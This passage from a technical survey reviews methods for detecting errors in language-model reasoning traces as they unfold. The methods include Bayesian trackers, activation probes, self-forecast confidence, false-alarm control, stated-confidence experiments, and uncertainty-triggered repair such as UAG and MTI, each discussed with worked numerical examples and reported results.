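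A wrong verdict on the answer can therefore distort the labels for the whole trace. In another example, a puzzle about five golfers, the model answered that Mya finished second-to-last. The paper counts this as an error, but the answer was right because it is given in the puzzle as printed there. The model's reasoning was full of contradictions, but the label for its last prefix came from a mistaken answer key.

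### Updating a belief as the text arrives

Song and colleagues' tracker estimates the probability that a trace will end in a right answer. It assumes that the reasoning is in one of two hidden states, reliable or unreliable, and can move between them. Let b be the probability of the reliable state after the previous prefix, e the chance of slipping into the unreliable state, and r the chance of recovering. Before the tracker takes account of the new text, the probability of the reliable state is

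m = b(1 − e) + (1 − b)r

Now let f be the probability of the new observation in the reliable state and g its probability in the unreliable one. Bayes' rule gives the updated belief:

b′ = mf / (mf + (1 − m)g)

Suppose b is 0.70, e is 0.05 and r is 0.10, so m is 0.695. The language model then writes "wait", which appears at 20% of the checks in reliable reasoning and 40% in unreliable reasoning. The belief falls to 0.139 / (0.139 + 0.122) = 0.53. If "wait" appears again at the next check, the belief falls to 0.38, even if the second "wait" only repeats the first doubt. Song and colleagues acknowledge that successive observations overlap heavily, but their model does not account for this.

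The tracker learns f and g from final answers. By default, every prefix of a successful trace counts as reliable, even if it contains a mistake. The "reliable" state therefore means that the text resembles traces that succeeded.

The researchers compared the tracker with simpler prefix-safe baselines, including the latest score, moving averages of the scores so far, and a classifier that combines scores with prefix length. They measured ranking by AUROC and probability quality by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A lower Brier score is better.

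In the table, the score-only tracker uses a single number at each prefix, such as token entropy. The text version uses words such as "check", "mistake" and "maybe". The AUROC columns show the difference from the best baseline, and the Brier column shows the difference from a moving average.

| Problems and model | Wrong answers | AUROC, score only | Brier, score only | AUROC, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
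| MATH-500 level 1, DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 40.1% | −0.004 | −0.026 | +0.031 |
| MATH-500 level 2, DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 45.8% | −0.015 | −0.041 | +0.020 |
| MATH-500 level 4, DeepSeek distilled 7B | 59.4% | −0.020 | −0.120 | +0.104 |
| MATH-500 level 5, DeepSeek distilled 7B | 71.1% | +0.017 | −0.156 | +0.110 |
| MATH-500 level 5, Qwen 3 14B | 47.2% | −0.024 | −0.123 | −0.021 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek distilled 7B | 28.3% | −0.007 | −0.010 | +0.056 |
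| RIMO-N (olympiad), DeepSeek distilled 14B | 46.6% | −0.043 | −0.163 | +0.030 |
| RIMO-N (olympiad), Qwen 3 14B | 43.7% | −0.065 | −0.133 | +0.045 |
| AIME 2025, DeepSeek distilled 14B | 51.7% | −0.107 | −0.182 | −0.004 |

The score-only tracker gave better probabilities than the moving average in all nine settings, but in eight of them it ranked traces less well than the best baseline did.

Probabilities can improve while the ranking stays the same, as with Zhao's four formulas. Suppose a monitor gives two right traces probabilities of 0.98 and 0.94, and two wrong traces 0.96 and 0.92. Its AUROC is 0.75, but its Brier score is 0.44 because it gives the wrong traces such high probabilities. If the four numbers, from highest to lowest, become 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the Brier score falls to 0.20 and the AUROC stays at 0.75. Much of the tracker's benefit seems to come from improving the probabilities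 in this way, without changing the ranking. Its advantage over the latest score was also less consistent once the researchers had calibrated that score.

The text version improved ranking in seven of the nine settings, which suggests that the wording held information that the numerical scores lacked. To test whether the Bayesian update mattered, Song and colleagues gave the same words, scores and length to a logistic classifier. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the tracker's lead shrank from 0.110 to 0.069. On the olympiad problems, it shrank to about 0.02, using the best version of the tracker in each split. With the DeepSeek model, a fixed version scored 0.102 below the classifier.

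Most of the ability to rank traces came late in the reasoning. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, a version that combined scores with other features had an AUROC of 0.500 after 5% of the trace, 0.586 after 25%, 0.733 after 75% and 0.786 at the end. On the olympiad problems, thresholds set to catch most failing traces would have saved about half the computation spent on those traces, but would also have flagged 45% to 51% of the successful ones.

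Song and colleagues also had the model continue from each prefix four times and compared the tracker's beliefs with the results. The tracker had better (lower) Brier scores than the raw scores on all three problem sets, but its beliefs were only weakly correlated with success (−0.11, 0.07 and 0.15). In the set with the negative correlation, 33% of the continuations succeeded and the tracker's Brier score was 0.247. Predicting 33% for every prefix would have scored 0.222 or lower.

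### Probes for answers along the way

Long reasoning traces often reach an answer, question it and try another route. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether a probe could tell which of these intermediate answers were correct. They divided each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the answer from each part and compare it with the right one. The probe takes the activations at the last token of the part, written here as a list of numbers h. In its simplest form it computes a weighted sum and squeezes it into a probability:

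p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant c. This linear form was often enough, and elsewhere the researchers used a small neural network.

For an 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME competition problems and 0.67 on logic questions. Calibration errors ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across six reasoning models. A probe on the ordinary Llama 3.1, which was not trained to reason at length, did much worse on MATH. As in most such studies, the test pooled different questions, so the probes may partly detect how hard a question is.

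The activations also predicted whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. Accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of each part. It was 14% lower a tenth of the way through, 10% lower at the midpoint and 5% lower just before the end. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so a probe that always predicted "right" would have scored about 77%. AUROC, which would be no better than chance for such a probe, also rose as the answer approached.

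### Whether probes transfer to new tasks

A monitor in use will be applied to problems unlike the ones its probe was trained on. Zhang and colleagues found that probes still ranked well when moved between similar kinds of mathematics. The Llama probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH, and the one trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K. But the GSM8K probe scored only 0.56 on logic questions.

Calibration transferred to new tasks less reliably than ranking did. The probe trained on logic questions ranked AIME answers as well as the probe trained on AIME did (0.81 against 0.80), but its calibration error was 0.31 instead of 0.10. For probes trained on MATH, a likely cause is that the model was right less often on AIME. About 77% of its intermediate answers were right on MATH and 35% on AIME, so a probe fitted to the MATH rate would be overconfident on AIME. A threshold such as "stop below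 50%" could therefore fail on a new task even if the probe still ranked answers well.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven sets of mostly factual questions. Raw activations and attention patterns did best when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and a few hundred labelled examples were enough for training. All the probes lost accuracy on other datasets, especially when the type of question changed. Probes with more compact inputs, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, lost less, while more complex classifiers generally transferred worse. When the researchers tested probes on individual claims in long factual texts, some combinations of input and topic performed close to chance. These tests mostly used direct answers, so they are indirect evidence about long reasoning.

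Results on reasoning tasks are similar. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that probes trained on one of 25 tasks and tested on another beat chance in 587 of 600 pairs. However, the average AUROC was only 0.71 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen when the two tasks were of the same type, and 0.65 and 0.62 when they were of different types. Llama probes trained on arithmetic scored between 0.55 and 0.60 on other types of reasoning. Probes therefore detect something that different tasks share, but too weakly for a monitor to rely on them without labelled examples from its own task.

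A probe's high accuracy within one collection of problems can also be misleading. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) warns that if each label comes from a different dataset, a probe can succeed by recognising the dataset. In a mixture of GSM8K and AIME, for example, a probe that recognised only the style of AIME problems would seem to detect errors if the model made most of its errors on AIME.

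### Training a model to forecast its own success

Sampling several continuations of a partial answer directly estimates its chance of success, but doing this while a system is running takes a lot of compute. In *Mind the Generation Process*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) do the sampling in advance. Their method, FineCE, cuts answers short, has the model complete each fragment several times, and records the share of completions that are correct. If six of ten are correct, the target confidence is 0.6. The researchers then fine-tune the model to write that number when given the fragment.

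Building the training data could still take a lot of computation. With ten completions at each point and three rounds of cutting, sampling every branch would take 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 generations per question. Han and colleagues group similar fragments and continue from only one representative of each group. With three groups per round, this takes 100 generations.

FineCE can estimate confidence at the end of a paragraph, about every 50 tokens, or whenever token entropy passes a threshold. On GSM8K, its AUROC after the first paragraph was 0.738 for Llama 2, 0.662 for Llama 3.1 and 0.668 for Qwen 2.5. After the next-to-last paragraph, it was 0.777, 0.694 and 0.653. Seeing almost the entire solution improved the score only slightly for the two Llama models, and Qwen's score fell. Much of the early signal may therefore come from the question, which is already complete when the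 model starts writing.

FineCE also has an optional correction that blends the confidence at one point with the confidence at later points along sampled continuations. This may improve the estimate, but a live monitor would have to wait for the later text or use extra compute to generate it. The researchers switched the correction off for these comparisons, so the figures above do not rely on later text.

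### Dialogue and tool use

Conversations and tasks that use tools have natural points at which to check for errors. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) compares scoring a whole interaction once with scoring each step separately. The tests used GSM8K math problems, which a model solved with a calculator in about five steps on average, and CoQA conversations, in which it answered an average of 13.5 linked questions about a passage. Each step's score depends only on the interaction so far, and a low score at any step can flag the whole response.

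| Scoring method | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, by step | CoQA, whole | CoQA, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama scorer | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| Probe on activations | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |

Scoring step by step helped every method on CoQA, where one wrong reply can be hard to spot in a long conversation, but it hurt two of the four on GSM8K. Self-Certainty fell below chance. Mavi and colleagues attribute this to the calculator, because its output becomes part of the text and distorts the model's probabilities. GPT-4.1-mini did better when given the complete solution, perhaps because an odd-looking step can make sense once the rest is visible.

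In 60 of the 879 GSM8K test cases, the model reached the right answer through at least one faulty step. The fine-tuned scorer caught 60% of these cases when it scored each step and 37% when it scored the whole response. Whether flagging these cases is useful depends on whether the user needs sound reasoning or only a correct answer.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

Each additional check gives a monitor another chance to be wrong about a sound trace. If it has a 1% false-alarm rate at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps is

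1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

Scores from neighbouring prefixes are rarely independent, because the prefixes share most of their text. If the scores all rose and fell together, the false-alarm rate for the whole trace would stay at 1%, and if no two false alarms fell in the same trace, it would reach 50%. The per-step rate alone does not determine where a real monitor falls in that range. *Who Drifted* (2026) found high false-alarm rates in a related setting, monitoring automated evaluations of language models for changes over time. A standard test, repeated without correction, raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

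One remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the checks. Allowing 0.02% at each of 50 steps keeps the total at or below 1% however the scores are related. But this requires fixing the number of steps in advance, and the strict threshold will miss many real errors. If the number of steps is unknown, each check can get a smaller allowance than the one before, so that the sum never exceeds the limit. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) gives the j-th test a share of 6/(π²j²). With a total of 1%, the first test gets 0.61%, the second 0.15% and the fiftieth 0.0002%, so late errors become very hard to flag.

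*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the threshold using whole traces. It records the highest alarm score in each trace that ended in a right answer. A threshold that only 1% of these maxima exceed gives a false-alarm rate of about 1% per trace. This accounts for differences in trace length and correlation between scores, because both affect the maxima. The method also raises the threshold slightly to allow for chance in the sample. To be 95% sure of staying within a 1% rate, it needs at least 299 successful traces.

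They also propose a score that accumulates evidence over the trace:

M = p(scores so far | wrong answer) / p(scores so far | right answer)

If these probabilities were known exactly, an alarm at M = 100 would go off in at most 1% of successful traces, however often the monitor checked. The same mathematics underlies rules for when to stop reasoning, such as the one in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026). In practice, Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate the ratio from data, so they still set the threshold from the maxima of successful traces. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that a threshold set this way can also be lower than 100 and so catch more failures, although an unlucky sample can break the guarantee.

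These guarantees limit false alarms only on traces like those in the calibration sample, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy them. They also depend on what counts as a false alarm. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that a statistically valid detector may miss errors of meaning unless its labels are suited to finding them. With Sadhuka and colleagues' labels, an alarm on a faulty step counts as false whenever the final answer is right.

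## Confidence stated in words, and experiments that inject doubt

A monitor that can read only text can prompt the model to state its confidence as a percentage after each step. Theron tested whether this percentage falls when the model makes a mistake, and what happens when a program replaces it with a lower one. In four open-weight models, the percentage hardly changed at the first wrong step. Inserting a low percentage there led the models to correct more of their mistakes, but doing so after a sound step led them to abandon correct reasoning.

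### A percentage after every step

The models were Qwen 2.5 (7B), Llama 3.1 (8B), Mistral (7B) and Phi-4 (14.7B). None is a reasoning model. Each attempted 400 or 550 problems from GSM8K and the middle levels of MATH-500 eight times, which produced 15,200 traces across the four models. After every step, the model rated that step and then gave an "on-track rating" for all the steps so far.

Theron kept only the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its usable attempts. This removed problems that the model could not solve at all, where no intervention would help. Of the 3,873 remaining traces, 2,017 contained a wrong step. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each of these using a reference solution, without access to the ratings. In a test on ProcessBench, it chose the exact step that human annotators had marked in 85 of 100 faulty solutions, and found no error in 97 of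 100 correct ones. Theron also labelled 30 of the experiment's traces by hand, and Claude's labels matched on 28.

| | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with a wrong step | 489 | 701 | 761 | 66 |
| Mean on-track rating at the first wrong step | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Mean on-track rating in error-free traces | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| First wrong steps where the rating fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
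| Matching sound steps where it fell that much | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| AUROC among steps at the same position | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

The AUROCs measure how well the on-track rating separates sound prefixes from those with an error. Phi-4 wrote 100% so often that nearly every comparison was a tie, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Llama's ratings are a weak signal of error, since large drops were about twice as common at wrong steps as at sound ones. But large drops would be a poor way to catch errors. If one step in ten were a first wrong step, only about 19% of large drops would occur at one, and more than 91% of those errors would occur without a large drop.

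The on-track rating should also fall with each added step, but it stayed within half a point of the rating for the latest step alone, so the models seem to have mostly repeated one number for both. At the first wrong step, Qwen's on-track rating was 9.2 points higher than the product of its step ratings.

Theron had also suspected that when a rating dropped at an error, it might rebound unusually fast, hiding the mistake from a monitor. The data showed no such effect, but they included only 117 drops, three quarters of them from Llama.

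### Replacing the percentage

For the second part, Theron cut faulty traces right after the first wrong step, added two ratings and had the model continue eight times. Three versions set both ratings to 95%, 50% or 10%, and a fourth used the model's own. A fifth also used the model's own ratings but added a sentence to point out that the step contained an error. Theron ran each version under ordinary instructions and again with a rule to re-examine earlier steps whenever the model's on-track rating was below 50%.

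The experiment used 80 faulty traces per model, or 25 for Phi-4. Theron also cut error-free traces at similar positions and inserted ratings of 95% or 10%. Together, the two sets produced 27,568 continuations.

The table compares ratings of 10% and 95%. Gains and losses are in percentage points.

| Model | Instructions | Corrected after a 95% rating | Corrected after a 10% rating | Gain at a wrong step | Loss at a sound step | Break-even precision |
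|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Ordinary | 21.2% | 27.5% | 6.3 | 3.5 | 35.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Re-examine | 23.0% | 38.0% | 15.0 | 5.7 | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | Ordinary | 10.6% | 20.8% | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | Re-examine | 16.6% | 32.5% | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Mistral | Ordinary | 4.7% | 8.4% | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67.3% |
| Mistral | Re-examine | 6.9% | 9.4% | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | Ordinary | 2.0% | 24.5% | 22.5 | 18.1 | 44.6% |
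| Phi-4 | Re-examine | 3.5% | 38.5% | 35.0 | 9.0 | 20.5% |

Under ordinary instructions, the low rating raised the correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 points. The two versions differ only in the number, so the number must cause the difference. A rating of 50% produced most of the gain in every model except Llama, which corrected clearly more errors at 10%.

Most attempts at correction still failed. The highest correction rate was 43.0%, for Phi-4 when the added sentence said outright that the step was wrong. Under the re-examination rule, a 10% rating alone produced a correction rate within about four percentage points of that sentence's rate in every model except Mistral, although the rating didn't indicate what the mistake was.

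The models were almost as likely to reconsider sound steps as wrong ones. Under the re-examination rule, Llama's continuations contained words such as "wait" or "mistake" 92.3% of the time after a wrong step and 91.7% after a sound one. For Phi-4, the rate was 83.5% in both cases. After a sound step, Phi-4 still reached the right answer 81.2% of the time, compared with only 53.4% for Llama, so Phi-4 must often have confirmed the step and moved on.

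The comparison with a 95% rating may also overstate how useful the low rating would be in practice, where the alternative to an alarm is to leave the model's own rating in place. Compared with the model's own rating, the low rating's gain under ordinary instructions is 7.4 points instead of 10.2 for Llama, and 1.8 instead of 3.7 for Mistral. Theron did not test the models' own ratings after sound steps, so the loss there compared with leaving those ratings in place is unknown.

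### When an alarm is worth raising

These gains outweigh the losses only if enough of the alarms are right. Suppose an inserted doubt raises the chance of a correct answer by r = 10 percentage points after a wrong step and lowers it by d = 20 points after a sound one. If 60 of 100 alarms are right, the system gains 60 × 0.10 = 6 correct answers and loses 40 × 0.20 = 8. If 70 are right, it gains 7 and loses 6. By the break-even rule, the share of correct alarms must exceed d / (r + d) = 20 / 30, or two thirds.

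For Llama under the re-examination rule, the same formula gives 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8) = 58.9%. Mistral needs more than four alarms in five to be right under that rule, because it corrects few errors and often abandons sound reasoning. Phi-4 appears to need one in five, but that figure relies on a loss estimated from only 18 sound traces. If the true loss were 18.1 points, as under ordinary instructions, Phi-4 would need about one in three.

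Few of the methods for finding wrong steps would be precise enough. Wen and colleagues' best result gives a calculated precision of 22.5%, which passes only the lowest of the eight thresholds. Alarms on error-free responses would reduce that precision further.

Some thresholds may also be too low. Measuring the gain against the models' own ratings, with the loss unchanged, raises the threshold under ordinary instructions from 56% to 64% for Llama and from 67% to 81% for Mistral. The re-examination rule may itself lower accuracy, since it applies to every trace, with or without an alarm. After a sound step and a 95% rating, Llama was right 81.8% of the time under ordinary instructions and 76.2% under the rule. The break-even figures don't include this difference.

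### Failing to register an error or failing to report it

Theron offers three explanations for the flat ratings. A model may be biased towards text that treats a step it has already written as correct. It may be unable to recognise the mistake in any setting. Or its internal computation may reflect the mistake while the percentage it states does not.

The injection results do not establish that the model had already detected the errors it corrects after a low rating, because the same rating also makes it revise correct steps. The model also corrects some errors by chance when it continues from the same point again. Qwen recovered from 21.4% of its errors with its own ratings left in place.

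One way to test for bias towards a model's own text is to show it the same error as if someone else had written it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The gap between the two is the "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after own error / accuracy after user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 20% of the time after an error in its own reply and 80% after the same error in the user's message, its blind spot is 75%.

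The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 non-reasoning models. For Llama 3.1, it ranged from 83% to 97% on the three test sets, so the model could correct many errors that it usually left alone in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%.

But Tsui inserted these errors artificially. When the models saw their own natural mistakes in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to recognise the rest. Theron's models might do better on such a test, because that study used only problems that the model sometimes solved.

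Models' activations appear to contain useful information that their stated confidence leaves out. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report that stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, stated confidence predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.674, while a probe on the model's activations reached 0.953. The probe's AUROC was lower on two of the models that Theron tested, at 0.737 on Qwen 2.5 (7B) and 0.811 on Llama 3.1.

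These labels cover whole traces, so the probe may be detecting a hard problem or a generally poor attempt rather than a particular mistake. It reached 0.787 on the first step alone, when many traces would not yet contain an error. Difficulty is probably not the whole explanation, because wrong traces also scored as more suspect than right ones on the same problem. The probability of the text did no better than stated confidence (0.676), so token probabilities alone did not supply the information missing from stated confidence.

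Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted wrong results into chains of arithmetic. Probes distinguished the altered chains from the originals with AUROCs above 0.98 in all five models. But the models' stated confidence fell almost entirely at the two ends of the scale, and low-confidence answers were wrong about as often as high-confidence ones.

This is good evidence that a model can register an error without reporting it, but only for errors that a program inserted. The probes also could not predict which inserted errors would lead to a wrong final answer (0.47 to 0.53).

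Results are weaker for failures that occur naturally. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could find the step after which a reasoning trace could no longer be rescued. In two small reasoning models, no single probe located that step better than a rule that used only the length of the trace.

Theron's labelled traces would allow a more direct test. The same model could judge its own steps in a fresh prompt with the ratings removed, and researchers could compare its token probabilities and activations at wrong steps with those at sound steps in the same position. If the model caught errors in the fresh prompt that its original ratings missed, bias towards its own text would be the likely reason for the misses. If only the internal measures separated wrong steps from sound ones, the problem would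 be in how the model reports its uncertainty. If neither the fresh prompt nor the internal measures separated them, the model probably does not register the errors. Theron proposes the fresh prompt and the token probabilities as future tests but ran neither.

### Doubt and backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models might behave differently, because their training gives them practice at revising their work. Tsui found that their blind spots were small or absent. When its own reply contained an error, Phi-4 still got the right answer 32.5% of the time, compared with 70.7% for a version trained to reason. Adding "Wait" raised the ordinary Phi-4's accuracy to 70.1%.

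Hesitant wording is an unreliable sign of low internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with versions trained on long reasoning traces. A grading model scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. On graduate-level questions, Llama's average score fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after the training, while its token confidence, as measured by DeepConf's method, rose slightly from 0.74 to 0.79. Qwen's average score fell from 0.96 to 0.58, but its token confidence fell only from 0.91 to 0.82. A monitor that treated every "wait" or "maybe" as a sign of low token confidence would often be wrong. The study did not test whether the hesitant steps contained more errors.

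In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal confidence affects backtracking. They studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models at points where the trace had reached an answer and could have stopped. The models often proposed an answer many times, but about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, so much of the backtracking rechecked an answer without changing it.

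At each such point, the researchers prompted the model for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. They then calculated a "confidence direction" from the activations:

v = average activation at high confidence − average activation at low confidence

Adding v during generation should make the model behave as if it were more confident, and subtracting it should do the opposite. Subtracting v at a proposed answer raised the probability of a next word such as "Wait" or "But" by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding v lowered that probability by 22 to 34 points.

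For comparison, they built a "stopping direction" from the difference between final answers and answers after which the model continued. The table shows how much the outcome differed between adding and subtracting the best version of each direction.

| Model | Direction | Probability of backtracking (points) | Stated confidence (0 to 9 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 58.5 | 4.7 |
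| Olmo 3 | Stopping | 55.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | 64.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | Stopping | 64.1 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled | Confidence | 74.4 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled | Stopping | 81.4 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the stopping direction, although it was derived only from stated confidence. The stopping direction had much less effect on stated confidence. The two directions were nearly unrelated numerically, so the confidence direction doesn't just measure whether the model is about to stop.

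These results are some evidence that the models' stated confidence does not reflect their internal confidence. In traces with wrong answers, stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 stopped at a proposed answer (correlations of 0.09 and −0.03). The position of their activations along the confidence direction correlated more strongly with stopping (0.36 and 0.58). But this shows only that internal confidence is linked to stopping, and a model can stop confidently at a wrong answer. For the distilled DeepSeek model, the activations had no such relationship with stopping across the whole test set.

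Cheng and colleagues also caution that steering a model along this direction does not show that the model uses it the same way without steering. They did not look for individual wrong steps, so a monitor based on the confidence direction might predict when a model will recheck an answer but not whether the answer needs rechecking.

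## Going back or repairing when uncertainty jumps

A monitor can also respond to a jump in uncertainty by having the model rewrite the latest step or by changing its next word. Several methods of this kind raise accuracy, but that doesn't show that the monitor found a mistake, because a second attempt, a worked example or a prompt to reconsider might help at any point. A better test is to compare the repair with the same repair made at random points. The papers introducing the first three methods below don't include this test. Ding and colleagues ran it and found that revisions at points chosen by entropy helped more than revisions at random points.

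### Returning to the last complete step

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Flux*, developed an early version of the approach, called uncertainty-aware adaptive guidance (UAG). It compares the surprisal of each token with that of the token before:

jump = −ln p(this token) + ln p(previous token)

If the model gave the previous token a probability of 0.9 and gives the current one 0.2, surprisal rises from 0.11 to 1.61, a jump of 1.50. A drop in probability from 0.09 to 0.02 produces the same jump, because the size of the jump depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

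UAG intervenes when the jump in uncertainty from one token to the next exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 16. If uncertainty were measured in nats, a jump that large would require a token almost nine million times less probable than the one before it, which a model would hardly ever produce. UAG clearly intervened more often than such tokens would occur, so its scores were probably on some other scale.

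Yin and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. In one attempt, a Llama 2 model correctly worked out that 13 eggs were left after breakfast, but then wrote that all 13 went into muffins. It multiplied 13 by 4 to get 52 muffins and answered $104. The model was noticeably less certain when it wrote "baked", where the mistake began. It was also uncertain about "muffins", but the researchers thought this was only because the word is rare, and they did not count such words as errors.

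After an alarm, UAG deletes the suspect step and returns to the end of the last complete one, which here is "16 - 3 = 13 eggs are left". It then looks for a worked example, meaning another question with its solution, to put in front of the problem. Each candidate gets two scores:

relevance = ln P(example | question and reasoning so far)

originality = −ln P(example | question)

Relevance is higher for examples that resemble the solution in progress. Originality is higher for examples that the model would not have expected from the question alone, since these are more likely to contain something new. The researchers weighted the two equally, so the combined score is half the rise in the example's log-probability once the model has also seen the partial solution. An example that rises from −120 to −110 scores 5. One that rises from −80 to −78 scores only 1, although it is more probable than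 the first example both before and after the model sees the partial solution.

The model then continues from the steps it kept, with the highest-scoring example placed before the question. If surprisal jumps again during the next step, UAG tries the next example. In the egg problem, the model this time wrote that Janet uses 4 eggs for muffins, found that 9 were left, and answered $18.

The examples come from the model's own solutions to other test questions that it completed without an alarm. Nobody checks these solutions, so some examples may be wrong.

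### Whether the trigger or the example helped

The table shows the results for Mistral-7B with one solution per problem. Token counts are averages over the six arithmetic tasks.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Average accuracy, six tasks | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 41.9% | 57.4% | 178 |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting | 38.9% | 59.5% | 88 |
| Longer worked examples | 43.7% | 60.4% | 125 |
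| UAG | 46.7% | 62.8% | 152 |

Compared with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, which puts the same few worked examples before every question, UAG raised accuracy on GSM8K by 7.8 percentage points and used about 73% more tokens across the arithmetic tasks. But ordinary prompting was a weak baseline on GSM8K, where it did worse than giving no examples. UAG's lead over prompting with the longer examples was 3.0 points. The token counts also leave out the computation used to score candidate examples, because the model reads those examples and does not generate them.

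These gains could arise even if the alarms did not help identify wrong answers. Suppose a monitor flagged half of all problems at random, and a well-chosen example corrected 20% of the wrong answers among them without changing any right ones. If 61% of answers were wrong, as with ordinary prompting, accuracy would rise by 0.5 × 0.61 × 0.20, or 6.1 percentage points.

Yin and colleagues tested random examples, which performed worse than those chosen by relevance and originality. Leaving out originality lowered performance by an average of 5.7%. The choice of example therefore matters, but they did not test placing the same examples at random or fixed positions.

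They also varied the threshold. Accuracy on GSM8K rose as the threshold increased to 16, then fell quickly. They think that at lower thresholds the method disturbed many solutions that were already right, while at higher ones it missed too many errors. This is some evidence that the size of the jump matters, but changing the threshold changes both where and how often the method intervenes.

The paper's appendix reports a more direct test of detection, using faulty solutions from GSM8K and from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several pieces of common knowledge. UAG located the error in 60% of the GSM8K cases and 81% of the StrategyQA cases, and corrected 43% and 55%. A version of GPT-3.5 that read the solutions did somewhat better, locating 71% and 83% of the errors and correcting 57% and 69%.

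Every solution in this test contained an error, so the test gives no false-alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every step would have found all the errors. The test also didn't compare these repairs with the same repair made elsewhere in the solution, so some of the corrections might have happened without an accurate trigger.

### Adjusting only the uncertain tokens

Minimal test-time intervention (MTI), which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, developed, never goes back. It changes the model's prediction before the next token is chosen, and only where entropy exceeds a threshold. At those positions, the model makes a second prediction with the words "OUTPUT ERROR" added to the end of the text. MTI then moves the original prediction away from this second one:

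new score = 1.5 ln p(token | text) − 0.5 ln p(token | text + "OUTPUT ERROR")

Suppose that after "12 × 4 =" the model gives "46" a probability of 0.5, "48" 0.4 and "44" 0.1. With the two extra words, these become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, the adjusted prediction gives "48" 0.52 and "46" 0.39, so the right answer is now the most likely. This works only if the added words make wrong tokens more likely.

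Contrasting two predictions is called classifier-free guidance, and it is usually done at every token. The next table compares the two approaches on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and coding, with greedy decoding and an entropy threshold of 0.5.

| Model | No guidance | Guidance at every token | Guidance at uncertain tokens | Share of tokens adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
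| DeepSeek R1 distilled (7B) | 61.7% | 65.2% | 71.0% | 21.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.8% | 67.7% | 68.5% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 79.4% | 79.4% | 82.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 82.3% | 82.5% | 85.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 88.7% | 86.0% | 89.6% | 31.2% |

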